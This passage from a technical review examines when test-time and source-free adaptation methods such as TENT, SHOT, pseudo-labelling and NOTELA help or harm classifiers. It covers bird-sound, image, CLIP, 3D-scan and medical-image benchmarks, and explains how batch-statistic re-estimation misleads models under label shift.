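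Overlapping bird sounds therefore can't explain all the failures. TENT, SHOT and re-estimation made the model worse even without overlap, on recordings with one label each, the setting they were designed for.

The control is less clear about why pseudo-labelling recovered, because both the recordings and the way the model computes its probabilities changed. Boudiaf and colleagues credit the softmax, which forces the model to favour some species in every clip. But at Powdermill, where clips had 3.2 labels on average, the filter probably discarded most of them, and the remaining clips may contain a different mixture of species and less noise. Running the original version of the model, with its separate probability for each species, on the filtered clips would have distinguished the two effects. The score also changed from mAP to accuracy, so the sizes of the gains and losses in the two tables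 are not comparable.

Boudiaf and colleagues name several other differences from the image benchmarks that could be responsible. The data are sounds, some species are far more common than others, and the shift is unusually large. One species may also have songs and calls that sound nothing alike, which makes the task harder. The study shows that the methods can do serious harm on realistic data, but because it did not vary these factors separately, it cannot identify the cause.

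Shao, Liao and colleagues (2025), in *An Investigation of Test-time Adaptation for Audio Classification under Background Noise*, tested TENT on recordings of single spoken words with added noise from a running tap, an exercise bike or someone washing dishes. Each recording contained one of 30 words, and the shift was artificial, much as in the image-corruption benchmarks. TENT still raised the error rate under all three kinds of noise, as did test-time training with a second task suited to sound. A more elaborate method that combines several losses reduced the error on a simpler set of ten spoken digits, but its original version did harm on the 30-word task. Shao and colleagues traced this harm to the pseudo-label part of the loss.

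Adaptation can also do harm on images. Boudiaf and colleagues tuned the same methods on three corruptions from ImageNet-C, then ran them on four image collections. ImageNet-R contains artistic renditions of 200 of ImageNet's classes, and ImageNet-Sketch contains 50,000 sketches covering all 1,000. The table shows accuracy in percent.

| Method | CIFAR-10-C | ImageNet-R | ImageNet-Sketch | VisDA-C |
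|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct transfer | 56.7 | 23.2 | 21.7 | 51.8 |
| Re-estimated statistics | 80.1 | 24.5 | 22.6 | 65.6 |
| TENT | 82.7 | 28.8 | 27.6 | 71.0 |
| Pseudo-labelling | 83.9 | 26.5 | 2.0 | 50.2 |
| SHOT | 82.6 | 24.5 | 26.2 | 76.1 |

Pseudo-labelling had the highest accuracy of any method on CIFAR-10-C but lost nine tenths of its accuracy on the sketches. As with the bird recordings, settings that worked on one kind of shift failed on another. TENT, however, improved all four image results, so its poor results on the recordings depend on something these image collections lack.

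### NOTELA: noise, soft labels and neighbours

After seeing these failures, Boudiaf and colleagues designed NOTELA (noisy student teacher with Laplacian adjustment), a form of pseudo-labelling with three additions.

The first is noise from dropout, which switches off a random part of the network's activations while the network learns to predict its pseudo-labels. The same network generates those pseudo-labels without dropout, so it has to reach the same answer with part of its information missing. This discourages it from relying on a few features.

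The second addition is soft pseudo-labels, and the third is agreement among neighbours. Boudiaf and colleagues observed that the model's confidence dropped sharply on soundscapes, but suspected that its internal features still showed which clips were alike. NOTELA compares features from the network's second-to-last layer to list the k clips most similar to each clip. Two clips count as neighbours only if each is on the other's list.

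The pseudo-label of clip i is then

y_i ∝ p_i^(1/α) · exp( (λ/α) Σ_j w_ij p_j )

Here p_i is the model's prediction for the clip without dropout. The weight w_ij is 1/d if clip j is one of d mutual neighbours and zero otherwise, so the sum is the neighbours' average prediction. The setting α controls how soft the label is, and λ controls the influence of the neighbours. The symbol ∝ means the values must still be scaled to add up to one. For birds, the formula applies to each species separately, with the two outcomes "present" and "absent".

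Suppose the model gives a wren a probability of 0.40 in a clip, while its average for the neighbouring clips is 0.90. Boudiaf and colleagues always set λ equal to α. With both at 1, the value for "present" is 0.40 · exp(0.90) ≈ 0.98, and the value for "absent" is 0.60 · exp(0.10) ≈ 0.66. After scaling, the pseudo-label is 0.98 / (0.98 + 0.66), or about 0.60, so the neighbours have changed the label from probably absent to probably present. With α at 0.1, the other value in the search, the model's own prediction is raised to the tenth power and the label becomes about 0.04. The neighbours then make little difference unless the model is nearly undecided.

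On the High Sierras recordings, full NOTELA scored 78.1 mAP, compared with 63.8 for the unchanged model (direct transfer). NOTELA scored 77.0 without the neighbour term and 72.1 with hard labels. Without dropout it scored 61.3, below the unchanged model. Dropout noise was therefore the most important addition on that site, and the neighbour term made little difference.

The neighbour term mattered more at the test sites. The table compares NOTELA with the dropout student, which is essentially the same method without that term. The last two columns come from the version of the test with one bird per recording.

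| Site | Direct transfer (mAP) | Dropout student (mAP) | NOTELA (mAP) | NOTELA, single label (% accuracy) | Best other method, single label (% accuracy) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sierra Nevada | 56.2 | 60.5 | 66.0 | 73.5 | 62.5 (dropout student) |
| Powdermill | 50.9 | 49.2 | 62.0 | 90.5 | 93.1 (pseudo-labelling) |
| Hawai'i | 51.8 | 62.8 | 65.5 | 29.1 | 56.1 (dropout student) |
| Caples Creek | 48.7 | 56.0 | 58.5 | 43.9 | 39.3 (dropout student) |
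| Sapsucker Woods | 53.0 | 59.2 | 67.1 | 63.3 | 58.7 (pseudo-labelling) |
| Colombia | 46.6 | 44.5 | 50.6 | 32.5 | 32.7 (DUST) |

NOTELA raised mAP at all six sites, by 4.0 to 14.1 points, and had the highest mAP at each. Its cmAP was also higher than direct transfer's at every site. The dropout student slightly reduced performance at Powdermill and in Colombia. Its score often rose, levelled off and then declined as training continued, and choosing the right time to stop would have required labels.

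The single-label results are less one-sided. According to the paper's text, NOTELA had the best accuracy at four of the six sites, but the table shows it leading at only three (Sierra Nevada, Caples Creek and Sapsucker Woods). DUST was ahead by 0.2 points in Colombia, which may explain the discrepancy. In Hawai'i, NOTELA gained only 5 points over direct transfer while the dropout student gained 32, so the neighbour term seems to have reduced accuracy there.

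NOTELA never fell below direct transfer on the four image collections. It was the best method on ImageNet-R (33.0%) and ImageNet-Sketch (30.9%).

These results are strong, but they come from the researchers who developed the method in response to the failures on the bird data, and people are rarely the harshest critics of their own methods. Full replication was also difficult at first because the recordings from Caples Creek, Colombia and High Sierras had not been released when the paper appeared.

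### NOTELA in other hands

Büyükbaş, Aptoula and colleagues (2026), in *Source-Free Domain Adaptation for Multi-Label Image Classification*, tested NOTELA on images that can have several labels, such as "car" and "person". They used five adaptation tasks: two between collections of aerial photographs, two between ordinary photographs and clip art, and one from clear to artificially foggy street scenes. NOTELA beat the unchanged model on only two. Its average mAP was slightly higher, at 52.1 compared with 51.5, and its losses were also small, at most 2.6 points. They used one configuration for all tasks and did not tune it to the tasks' data, which is closer to real use than a long search but may have put NOTELA at a disadvantage.

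They also adapted SHOT and three newer single-label methods to the task. SHOT gained on three tasks and lost on two, by as much as 9.6 points, so its average equalled that of direct transfer. Two of its parts fit multi-label data badly. Its centroids assign one label to each image, however many objects the image contains. Its balance term, when applied to each class separately, is lowest when the class has an average probability of 0.5. For a class that occurs in 3% of images, this pushes the model towards predicting it in half of them.

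Büyükbaş and colleagues also tested a plain teacher-student method with no part that assumes one label per image. It gained one point on average but still did harm on three of the five tasks. As with the single-label control on birds, the number of labels matters but isn't the whole explanation. Only the method that Büyükbaş and colleagues had designed themselves helped on all five tasks.

### What bioacoustics has done since

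Later studies have separately measured parts of the shift that the 2023 experiments combined. Frean and Marsland (2026), in *Mitigating Domain Shift in Bird Call Recognition*, took recordings of the same New Zealand birds from two sources and matched the proportions of the species. With ordinary preprocessing, a model trained on one source was 38% to 47% less accurate on the other source than a model trained on that source. Label shift can't explain the loss, because the species proportions were nearly the same. Differences in equipment, location and recording practice may have caused it, but the study could not separate their effects.

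The most effective remedy was to smooth the spectrograms and subtract an estimate of the background noise, which reduced the two losses to 18% and 32%. Adversarial training, which uses data from both sources to make their features indistinguishable, added almost nothing, possibly because about 700 clips per source was too little data. Frean and Marsland did not test TENT, SHOT or pseudo-labelling.

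The target sites also differ from one another. Perry, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Studying domain shifts in bioacoustic recording style between focal and soundscape recordings*, described recordings by numerical indices of how varied and complex the sound is, which require no species labels. A simple classifier using one such index distinguished aimed recordings from soundscapes with 83% accuracy. Index values for aimed recordings were similar in all seven regions, but those for soundscapes varied from region to region. This variation may help explain why settings chosen at High Sierras failed at Hawai'i, although Perry and colleagues did not study adaptation.

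Pseudo-labelling has become a standard tool in bird sound recognition, but under easier conditions. The BirdCLEF competitions ask teams to identify species in soundscapes. For the 2024 competition, Lasseck repeatedly labelled recordings from the test region with his own model and trained it on the results, which improved it significantly (*Improving Bird Recognition using Pseudo-Labeled Recordings from the Target Location*). A year later, Cañas, Kahl and colleagues reported in *Overview of BirdCLEF+ 2025* that pseudo-labelling and self-training on unlabelled soundscapes were key to accuracy. Sydorskyi and Gonçalves, who came second that year, consistently scored above 0.9 on the public part of the test data once they used pseudo-labels. The score is the ROC-AUC, the chance that a clip containing a species ranks above a clip without it, so guessing gives 0.5.

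These teams kept their labelled training recordings and could train on them alongside the pseudo-labels, so true labels kept correcting the model. They also received a score on a third of the labelled test data each time they submitted a system, so they could notice if adaptation was doing harm and try something else. Source-free adaptation has neither the labelled training data nor these scores. *Unlabeled Echoes* (Fundel and Howard, 2026) likewise found that pseudo-labels raised accuracy on South African bat recordings by 10.7 points. That study used semi-supervised learning, which combines labelled and unlabelled examples.

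Google's bird researchers, including three who worked on the 2023 study, have concentrated on the source model instead. In *Perch 2.0*, van Merriënboer, Dumoulin and colleagues (2025) trained a classifier on 1.5 million labelled recordings of birds and other animals. They tested it on *BirdSet* (2024), a benchmark that pairs Xeno-Canto training data with soundscapes from several regions. They used direct transfer, scoring the frozen network's predictions without adapting it. The average ROC-AUC was 0.908, compared with 0.839 for the previous version of Perch. At Sapsucker Woods, cmAP rose from 0.28 to 0.47.

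The new version had more data, a larger network and a different training procedure, so no single change explains the gain. Van Merriënboer and colleagues did not adapt it to the soundscapes, so it is unknown whether TENT or SHOT would still harm a model this strong. For new tasks, they recommend keeping the network frozen and training a small classifier on its features with a few labelled examples.

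A small number of labels can change the choice of method. The organisers of BirdCLEF+ 2026 gave teams about an hour of labelled soundscapes, this time from the Pantanal wetlands in South America. *Can Tokens Compete?* (2026) reports that supervised methods that relied heavily on those recordings dominated the leaderboard.

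## How common the harm is on other data and with newer models

The bird study used one source model and one unusual kind of data. Studies of photographs, 3D scans, medical images and newer networks have found both large gains and large losses, sometimes with the same method in the same paper.

### TTAB: a comparison that favours adaptation

*On Pitfalls of Test-Time Adaptation* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2023) uses a benchmark called TTAB to compare ten methods, including batch-norm re-estimation, TENT, test-time training and a version of SHOT that adapts batch by batch. The target data include the highest-severity versions of CIFAR-10-C, CIFAR-100-C and ImageNet-C, as well as Office-Home, PACS and CIFAR-10.1. PACS contains photographs, art, cartoons and sketches of the same classes, and CIFAR-10.1 contains about 2,000 new photographs that closely resemble the original CIFAR-10 test set.

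Both of TTAB's protocols use the true test labels to choose settings. In the episodic protocol, a method takes up to 50 update steps on each batch, or 25 on the larger datasets. Zhao and colleagues check the predictions against the labels after each step and keep the most accurate version for that batch. In the online protocol, they also search for the best combination of learning rate and number of steps.

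This tuning requires labels, which are missing in real use. The scores in TTAB estimate what each method can achieve under nearly ideal conditions, so careless tuning is unlikely to explain a loss. But small episodic gains mean little, because the labels make it possible to discard an update that lowers accuracy.

The table gives error rates in percent. MEMO makes several randomly altered copies of each image and lowers the entropy of the model's average prediction across them.

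| Target data | Direct transfer | Re-estimated statistics | TENT, online | SHOT, online | MEMO, episodic | MEMO, online |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10-C | 44.3 | 27.5 | 21.7 | 21.0 | 38.1 | 85.2 |
| CIFAR-100-C | 68.7 | 56.5 | 49.9 | 46.8 | 65.3 | 96.3 |
| ImageNet-C | 82.4 | 72.3 | 61.9 | 62.4 | 81.3 | 99.4 |
| PACS | 39.5 | 27.6 | 22.7 | 17.8 | 39.4 | 75.5 |
| Office-Home | 39.2 | 39.6 | 37.6 | 35.5 | 37.6 | 91.3 |
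| CIFAR-10.1 | 12.8 | 19.0 | 17.9 | 14.8 | 10.8 | 14.2 |

Online TENT cut the error on ImageNet-C from 82.4% to 61.9%. On CIFAR-10.1 it raised the error from 12.8% to 17.9%, which is about 100 extra mistakes in 2,000 images. Re-estimating the normalization statistics without training raised the error there slightly more, so the new statistics probably caused most of TENT's increase. Episodic SHOT, which does not re-estimate them, had an error of 11.8%.

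The difference between artificial and natural shifts doesn't fully explain these results. The styles in PACS are natural in that no software corrupted the images, yet TENT and SHOT removed roughly half the errors. Office-Home also mixes styles, but the gains there were under four points. CIFAR-10.1 differs from both because its images look so much like the source data that adaptation has little to correct.

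When the model was reset, MEMO never did worse than direct transfer on these six datasets, although the label-based selection helped. Without resets, it raised the error on all six, to over 90% on three. According to the paper's figures, both online MEMO and online CoTTA did harm on average over CIFAR-10-C, CIFAR-10.1, Office-Home and PACS, although the paper's text mentions only online MEMO. Online CoTTA, a method for data that keep changing, had an average error of 41.6%, compared with 34.0% for direct transfer.

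### Misleading cues

TTAB also tests spurious correlations, which are cues that accompany a class in the source data but are unreliable elsewhere. The Waterbirds dataset contains birds cut from photographs and pasted onto new backgrounds. A model that has mostly seen waterbirds in front of water may rely on the background and fail on a waterbird in a forest. Zhao and colleagues therefore report the error for the combination of bird and background on which the model does worst.

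That error was 29.1% under direct transfer. Online TENT reduced it to 24.2%, but episodic TENT raised it to 37.7%, close to the 38.1% for re-estimation alone. Zhao and colleagues warn that TENT and SHOT may help on Waterbirds only when someone uses labels to select the model. Only test-time training and T3A, which adjusts just the final classifier, helped under every protocol they tried.

ColoredMNIST has two classes of digits, coloured red or blue, and how well colour predicts the class varies between domains. The source model had an error of 85.6%, far above the 50% expected from random guessing, so the model was probably relying on a colour cue that had reversed. Online test-time training had the lowest error, at 67.1%, which is still worse than guessing. Unlabelled digits don't directly show that red now goes with the other class.

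TTAB's largest losses came from changed class proportions, even though the images in that test were clean.

### How the source model changes the benefit

Zhao and colleagues saved copies of a 26-layer network at different stages of its training and adapted each copy to CIFAR-10-C. Copies that were more accurate before adaptation were more accurate afterwards. The researchers conclude that adaptation is more effective on better models, but this correlation alone is weak evidence for that, because a method that changed nothing would produce a perfect correlation. SHOT sometimes lowered the accuracy of the weakest copies, a more informative result that fits its need for a source model that places most examples in the right cluster.

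How the source model was trained also affects how much adaptation helps. Data augmentation alters the training images, for example by cropping or flipping them, so that the network learns to handle variation. AugMix blends several altered versions of each image, and PixMix blends in other pictures such as fractals. Before adaptation, networks trained with AugMix or PixMix did better on CIFAR-10-C than networks trained with simple cropping and flipping or no augmentation, but they gained much less from adaptation. Zhao and colleagues found the same trend in a wider convolutional network and a small transformer.

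They describe this as an adverse effect of good training practice. However, the fully trained AugMix and PixMix networks still had the highest accuracy after adaptation. Adaptation and stronger augmentation seem to correct some of the same errors, so augmentation leaves fewer for adaptation to correct. Someone who can retrain the source model would still benefit from the augmentation, but a large gain from adaptation on a plainly trained network may not carry over to a robust one.

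### Mild and severe versions of the same corruption

In the CIFAR-10-C tests by Guha Majumdar and Saha, TENT raised accuracy by 13.29 points on average but lowered it slightly in six of the 75 conditions. Those six were spread unevenly across the severity levels. Each row below covers 15 types of corruption, with accuracy in percent.

| Severity | Direct transfer | Re-estimated statistics | TENT | Conditions in which TENT did harm |
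|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 86.9 | 90.4 | 90.9 | 4 of 15 |
| 2 | 81.3 | 88.3 | 89.1 | 1 of 15 |
| 3 | 74.9 | 86.5 | 87.6 | 1 of 15 |
| 4 | 67.6 | 83.4 | 84.8 | 0 of 15 |
| 5 | 56.5 | 79.6 | 81.4 | 0 of 15 |

The overall harm rate of 8% therefore depends on the mix of conditions tested. It would have been 27% with only the mildest level of corruption and zero with only the two most severe. The type of corruption also mattered. TENT gained an average of 28 points for noise and 15 for blur, but only 5 for weather effects such as fog and frost, which left the source model fairly accurate.

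Re-estimation alone gained 12.17 points and did harm in seven conditions, nearly the same ones as TENT. At the mildest change of brightness, it lost 0.79 points and TENT lost 1.14, so most of TENT's loss appears to come from re-estimating the statistics. The study also included EATA, a version of TENT that skips uncertain or repetitive examples and limits changes to important parameters. EATA's accuracy differed from re-estimation's by only 0.09 points on average, and it also did harm in seven conditions. Its filter apparently left so few examples that the training had almost no effect.

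All of these figures come from one source model and altered versions of the same 10,000 photographs, so the severity at which adaptation stops doing harm could differ for another model.

### Vision transformers

Most of the results so far come from convolutional networks with batch normalisation. Many newer image classifiers are vision transformers, which divide an image into patches and learn how the patches relate to one another. They usually use layer normalisation, which computes a mean and variance for each image separately. Group normalisation also computes them separately for each image, but over groups of channels in a convolutional network. With either, the other images in a batch can't affect the statistics, but TENT can still train the layers' scale and shift.

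Zhao and colleagues tested two networks of each kind at the highest corruption severity. The table gives error rates in percent for online adaptation.

| Source model | Target data | Direct transfer | TENT | SHOT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-26, group normalisation | CIFAR-10-C | 30.9 | 36.8 | 20.8 |
| ResNet-50, group normalisation | ImageNet-C | 70.4 | 76.8 | 63.1 |
| ViT-Small, layer normalisation | CIFAR-10-C | 14.2 | 8.1 | 7.4 |
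| ViT-Base, layer normalisation | ImageNet-C | 66.9 | 43.3 | 47.6 |

TENT helped both transformers and harmed both convolutional networks. ViT-Base improved on all 15 corruptions, while ResNet-50 got worse on 11. On images with frost, ResNet-50's error rose from 57.7% to 81.6%. Batch statistics can't have caused this harm, so the entropy training must have. The comparison doesn't show what protected the transformers, because they differ from the ResNets in much more than their normalisation layers.

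Adaptation can harm transformers too. Yu and colleagues chose each method's settings on a single corruption, Gaussian noise, and then adapted a similar transformer to all 15 corruptions in ImageNet-C. TENT raised average accuracy from 31.6% to 51.1%, but accuracy on frost fell from 26.6% to 20.0%. Running TENT for ten passes over the data raised the average further, to 53.2%, so the longer run looks better if judged only by the average, even though accuracy fell to 0.9% on snow and 0.5% on frost.

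SHOT averaged 64.4% on the same transformer. NRC, which encourages similar predictions for similar examples, fell to 13.6% and did worse than the unchanged model on every corruption. But in the same study, NRC was the best method on Office-Home with a convolutional network.

### CLIP and other vision-language models

CLIP is a model trained to match images with text. It classifies a photograph by comparing it with phrases such as "a photo of a dog" and "a photo of a cat" and picking the closest match, so it can handle classes for which it had no labelled training set. Studies of adapting CLIP use this method, called zero-shot classification, in place of direct transfer.

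Many adaptation methods for CLIP build on test-time prompt tuning (TPT). TPT makes altered copies of an image, keeps those with confident predictions, and adjusts the numerical representation of the prompt to lower the entropy of their average prediction. TPT is episodic, so an error on one image can't affect the next. Other methods leave CLIP's parameters unchanged and either store features of earlier images for comparison or combine the predictions for several copies of an image.

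Huang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *What Drives Test-Time Adaptation for CLIP?*, tested 23 such methods in a shared codebase. On four natural variants of ImageNet, including sketches and a set of deliberately difficult photographs, zero-shot CLIP had an average accuracy of 57.2%. Twenty-one methods did better, the best of them reaching 63.0%. The worst method scored 1.6 points below zero-shot CLIP.

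The results were less favourable on ImageNet-C, where zero-shot CLIP scored 25.5% and seven methods scored lower. Five of the seven lost less than three points, but R-TPT dropped to 4.5% and BCA to 3.9%. R-TPT had gained 2.4 points on the natural variants, so you would not have predicted its drop from those results. BATCLIP, the best method on ImageNet-C, gained 5.4 points there but almost nothing on the natural variants.

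Much of the benefit seems to come from the altered copies and little from training. ZERO, which only takes a vote among the confident copies, scored 60.9% on the natural variants, one point more than TPT, but it lost 2.6 points on the corrupted images.

*The Illusion of Progress?* (Sheng, Liang and colleagues, 2025) re-examined the claimed gains because many papers had copied competing methods' scores from earlier publications instead of running the methods under the same conditions. On ten specialised datasets, such as aircraft models, flowers and satellite images, a version of CLIP scored 55.8% without adaptation and 57.8% with TPT. None of the six later methods that also adapt to one image at a time beat TPT, and ZERO fell just below the unadapted model. Methods that use earlier images did better, scoring up to 59.4%.

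Sheng and colleagues then applied seven one-image methods to SigLIP, a similar model with a different training loss. Six scored below unadapted SigLIP on the specialised datasets, three of them by less than half a point and one by five points. On the natural ImageNet variants, however, six of the seven helped, by up to 5.1 points.

A method can also work on plain CLIP but fail on a version already improved with labelled data. DPE raised plain CLIP's average accuracy on the specialised datasets from 55.8% to 57.6%. When Sheng and colleagues started from CoOp, a version of CLIP with a phrase learned from labelled images, DPE lowered the average from 56.2% to 51.0%, and accuracy on pet breeds fell by more than 25 points. They also found that higher accuracy often made the models less trustworthy in other respects, including how well their confidence matched their accuracy.

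Larger gains are possible when a method can use a whole batch. *Realistic Test-Time Adaptation of Vision-Language Models* (2025) reports that its method, StatA, raised CLIP's average over 11 datasets from 58.7% to 64.1% in one batch setting, with gains on every dataset.

### Three-dimensional scans

Gao, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Source-Free Domain Adaptation for Geospatial Point Cloud Semantic Segmentation*, adapted models that label each point in a 3D scan as road, building, vegetation and so on. They adapted one model from 3D scenes reconstructed from aerial images to drone laser scans, and another from aircraft laser scans to street-level scans in Toronto.

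The score is mean intersection over union (mIoU). For each class, it divides the number of correctly labelled points by the number of points that belong to the class, receive its label, or both. It then averages these ratios, so rare classes count as much as common ones.

| Transfer | Direct transfer | Re-estimated statistics | TENT | SHOT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aerial reconstructions to drone scans | 48.83 | 50.07 | 49.54 | 33.20 |
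| Aircraft scans to street scans | 56.09 | 40.36 | 36.53 | 61.31 |

On the drone scans, SHOT scored 15.63 points below direct transfer, while TENT scored slightly above it. The order reversed on the street scans, where SHOT gained 5.22 points and TENT lost 19.56, so choosing a method from its results on one transfer would have meant choosing the wrong one for the other.

Some classes lost much more than others. SHOT's score for vegetation on the drone scans dropped from 55.71 to 13.97. On the street scans, TENT's score for cars dropped from 46.89 to 8.78, although overall accuracy fell only from 92.3% to 87.5%. Roads and buildings make up about 78% of the points, so overall accuracy reflects little of the loss in other classes.

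Gao and colleagues ran these comparisons to introduce their own method, LoGo, which scored best on both transfers. They had little incentive to find better settings for TENT and SHOT.

### Medical images and tables

In *Tell2Adapt*, Shi, Li and colleagues (2026) tested how well six earlier source-free methods outline organs or diseased tissue in medical images. They report the Dice score, which is twice the area shared by the predicted and true outlines divided by the sum of their areas. A perfect outline scores 100.

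A model trained on abdominal magnetic resonance (MR) scans scored 47.4 on computed tomography (CT) scans without adaptation. The six methods reduced this to between 6.0 and 19.9. From CT to MR, the unadapted model scored 64.3, and all six methods scored below 20. Several methods missed some organs completely.

The same methods did better on other data. Three of the six improved the outlines of intestinal polyps in one transfer between two collections of endoscope images, and the best raised the score from 65.1 to 78.0. UPL, which was among the worst on the abdominal scans, improved the outlines of all four types of tumour-related tissue when the brain scans changed from one MR setting to another.

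Shi and colleagues were promoting their own method and ran each competing method with the settings from its original paper, so better tuning might have reduced the losses. Their method scored 88.2 on the abdominal CT scans, nearly as high as a model trained on labelled CT scans. But it takes its pseudo-labels from a large medical image model, so the result depends on information from outside the source model.

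*A Large Scale Benchmark for Test Time Adaptation Methods* (2025) is broader, covering twenty methods and seven types of medical image. It found that methods that transform the input images were more stable when the change in appearance was mild. The success of methods that estimate prior information about the target depended strongly on the type of image.

Evidence from tabular data, such as credit or hospital records, is more indirect. *AdapTable* (2024) examined four types of network on six datasets and found that predictions, including those about credit, voting and hospital readmission, were often underconfident. Training such high-entropy predictions to be more confident can make a model unstable. This is a reason for caution with TENT on tabular data, but it isn't a direct measurement of harm.

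### Gains and losses side by side

The table lists cases from these studies, with error rates converted to accuracy so that a higher score is always better. Different rows may use different metrics.

| Data and score | Type of shift | Method | Direct transfer | After adaptation | Study |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-C, accuracy | Severe corruption | TENT | 17.6 | 38.1 | Zhao and colleagues |
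| PACS, accuracy | Change of visual style | SHOT | 60.5 | 82.2 | Zhao and colleagues |
| CIFAR-10.1, accuracy | New photographs of the same kind | TENT | 87.2 | 82.1 | Zhao and colleagues |
| Waterbirds, accuracy on worst group | Misleading backgrounds | TENT | 70.9 | 75.8 | Zhao and colleagues |
| CIFAR-10-C, average accuracy | 75 mild to severe corruptions | TENT | 73.5 | 86.8 | Guha Majumdar and Saha |
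| ImageNet-C frost, accuracy (transformer) | Severe corruption | TENT | 26.6 | 20.0 | Yu and colleagues |
| Natural ImageNet variants, accuracy (CLIP) | Style and difficulty | TPT | 57.2 | 59.9 | Huang and colleagues |
| ImageNet-C, accuracy (CLIP) | Severe corruption | BCA | 25.5 | 3.9 | Huang and colleagues |
| Specialised datasets, accuracy (SigLIP) | New subject matter | ZERO | 73.9 | 71.4 | Sheng and colleagues |
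| Drone scans, mIoU | Different sensor and places | SHOT | 48.8 | 33.2 | Gao and colleagues |
| Street scans, mIoU | Different viewpoint | SHOT | 56.1 | 61.3 | Gao and colleagues |
| Abdominal CT, Dice | MR to CT | SRPL (best of six) | 47.4 | 19.9 | Shi and colleagues |
| Polyps, Dice | Different endoscope images | ProtoContra (best of six) | 65.1 | 78.0 | Shi and colleagues |

Some of these differences could change in a repeat run. In *Multi-Hypothesis Test-Time Adaptation to Mitigate Underspecification*, Shamsi, Guo and colleagues (2026) ran one entropy-based method five times on the same blurred images, changing only the random seed. Accuracy ranged from 32.9% to 45.1%, but they adapted to one image at a time, which is an especially unstable setting. In TTAB's tests on common shifts, repeated runs usually differed by less than half a percentage point, so TENT's loss on CIFAR-10.1 is probably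 not due to chance.

Published cases are not a random sample, so the share of losses in the table is not a reliable estimate of how often adaptation does harm in practice. People who invent a method tend to test it where it works and to report rivals that do worse, while people who study failures look for data on which the methods fail. Benchmarks also repeat the same few image collections, and several rows in the table share one. To estimate the real rate of harm, researchers would have to sample the situations in which people use these methods and record the result of direct transfer each time, which none of these studies did.

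## Changed class proportions and misleading batch statistics

In a pure label shift, the members of each class look the same as before, so an unchanged classifier recognises the same share of each class. If it gets 95% of cats and 90% of dogs right, its overall accuracy stays between those two figures whatever the mixture. But a new mixture changes the average input, and a method that corrects for this as if the classes' appearance had changed can make a model that was working well much less accurate.

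### How re-centring moves the boundary the wrong way

*Limitations of Post-Hoc Feature Alignment for Robustness* (Burns and Steinhardt, 2021) illustrates the problem with a classifier that takes a single number as input. Values are normally distributed around −2 for the negative class and +2 for the positive class, both with variance 1. When the classes are equally common, the best boundary is at 0, and about 2.3% of each class falls on the wrong side.

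Now suppose the negative class grows from 1/2 to 7/8 of the examples. The unchanged classifier still has an error of 2.3%, but the mean input falls from 0 to

7/8 · (−2) + 1/8 · 2 = −1.5

Re-estimating the mean, as AdaBN does, adds 1.5 to every input to bring the average back to zero. The negative class is now centred on −0.5 and the positive class on 3.5, while the boundary stays at 0. About 31% of the negative class falls on the wrong side, and the overall error rises to 27%. Matching the variance as well does not change the error here, because rescaling the values around zero moves none of them across the boundary.

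Adding 1.5 to every input has the same effect as moving the boundary from 0 to −1.5, but the boundary should move up instead. Negative examples are now seven times as common as positive ones, so an input slightly above zero is more likely to be negative. The best boundary is (ln 7)/4, or about 0.49, which would reduce the error to 1.4%.

Burns and Steinhardt found the same effect in real images. They applied AdaBN to CIFAR-10-C images from only some of the ten classes, but the network could still predict any of the ten. Accuracy fell as they removed classes, dropping below 50% when only one was left.

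The deep layers caused most of this damage. When Burns and Steinhardt kept the source statistics in the last 16 of the network's 37 batch-normalisation layers, accuracy stayed high even with a single class. Keeping them in the first layers did not help. Early layers mostly respond to edges and colours, which occur in every class, whereas later layers respond to features of particular classes. A batch of frog images may contain a normal number of edges but far more frog-like features than usual, and re-estimating the statistics subtracts the excess.

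### Shifts that affect only part of the data

Batch normalisation uses one mean and one variance per channel for all images and positions. AdaBN can therefore exactly undo a shift only if every activation x in a channel becomes ax + b, with the same a and b everywhere. Burns and Steinhardt describe two kinds of shift that break this condition even when the class proportions stay the same.

Batch statistics can mislead when the shift affects only part of each image. Suppose each image has two pixels. The first has an average brightness of 2 in one class and 6 in the other, and the classifier puts its boundary at 4. The second averages 4 in both classes, so the classifier ignores it. Blacking out the second pixel doesn't harm the unchanged classifier, but it lowers the mean over both pixels from 4 to 2. AdaBN restores the mean to 4 by raising both pixels by 2. This moves the darker class's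 average on the first pixel from 2 to 4, which is on the boundary, so half of that class is misclassified.

To test this on real images, Burns and Steinhardt blacked out the outer pixels, leaving a quarter of each picture's area visible. AdaBN lowered accuracy from the unchanged model's 65.0% to 52.5% on CIFAR-10, and from 22.6% to 11.8% on TinyImageNet, a collection of small photographs in 200 classes.

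In the other kind, the shift affects only some examples. Suppose half the negative class lies around −9 and half around −1, with the boundary again at 0. If the share around −9 rises to three quarters, the unchanged classifier makes fewer mistakes on that class. But the class mean falls from −5 to −7, so re-centring the class on −5 moves the group around −1 to around +1, on the wrong side of the boundary.

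Something similar happens on ordinary test photographs. Training often includes random crops, which leave a black strip at the edge of some images, but test images have no such strips. Their absence changes the average activations but doesn't hurt the source model. Burns and Steinhardt therefore also computed the target statistics from images altered in the same random ways as in training, while still making predictions on unaltered images. The table shows accuracy in percent. Stylized ImageNet contains ImageNet photographs with the textures and styles changed.

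| Target data | Direct transfer | AdaBN | AdaBN with training alterations |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ordinary test set | 94.8 | 92.8 | 94.8 |
| TinyImageNet, ordinary test set | 63.8 | 60.3 | 64.0 |
| ImageNet, ordinary test set | 76.1 | 75.6 | 76.0 |
| CIFAR-10-C | 72.3 | 83.6 | 86.7 |
| ImageNet-C | 38.1 | 46.9 | 43.3 |
| Stylized ImageNet | 7.1 | 10.2 | 8.4 |
| ImageNetV2 | 63.2 | 60.9 | 63.8 |

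AdaBN gained 8.8 points on ImageNet-C but lost 2.3 on ImageNetV2, a set of new photographs collected the same way as ImageNet. Burns and Steinhardt interpret AdaBN as a form of style transfer that maps the textures and contrast of the target images back to those of the source. ImageNetV2 differs little from ImageNet in style, so AdaBN has little to correct.

With the training alterations, the loss on ImageNetV2 became a gain of 0.6 points, so the mismatch between training and test images seems to have caused the loss. The same mismatch may explain part of the loss on CIFAR-10.1 in TTAB. The alterations aren't a complete remedy, however, because the result on ImageNet-C was 3.6 points lower with them.

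### Clean images with unbalanced classes

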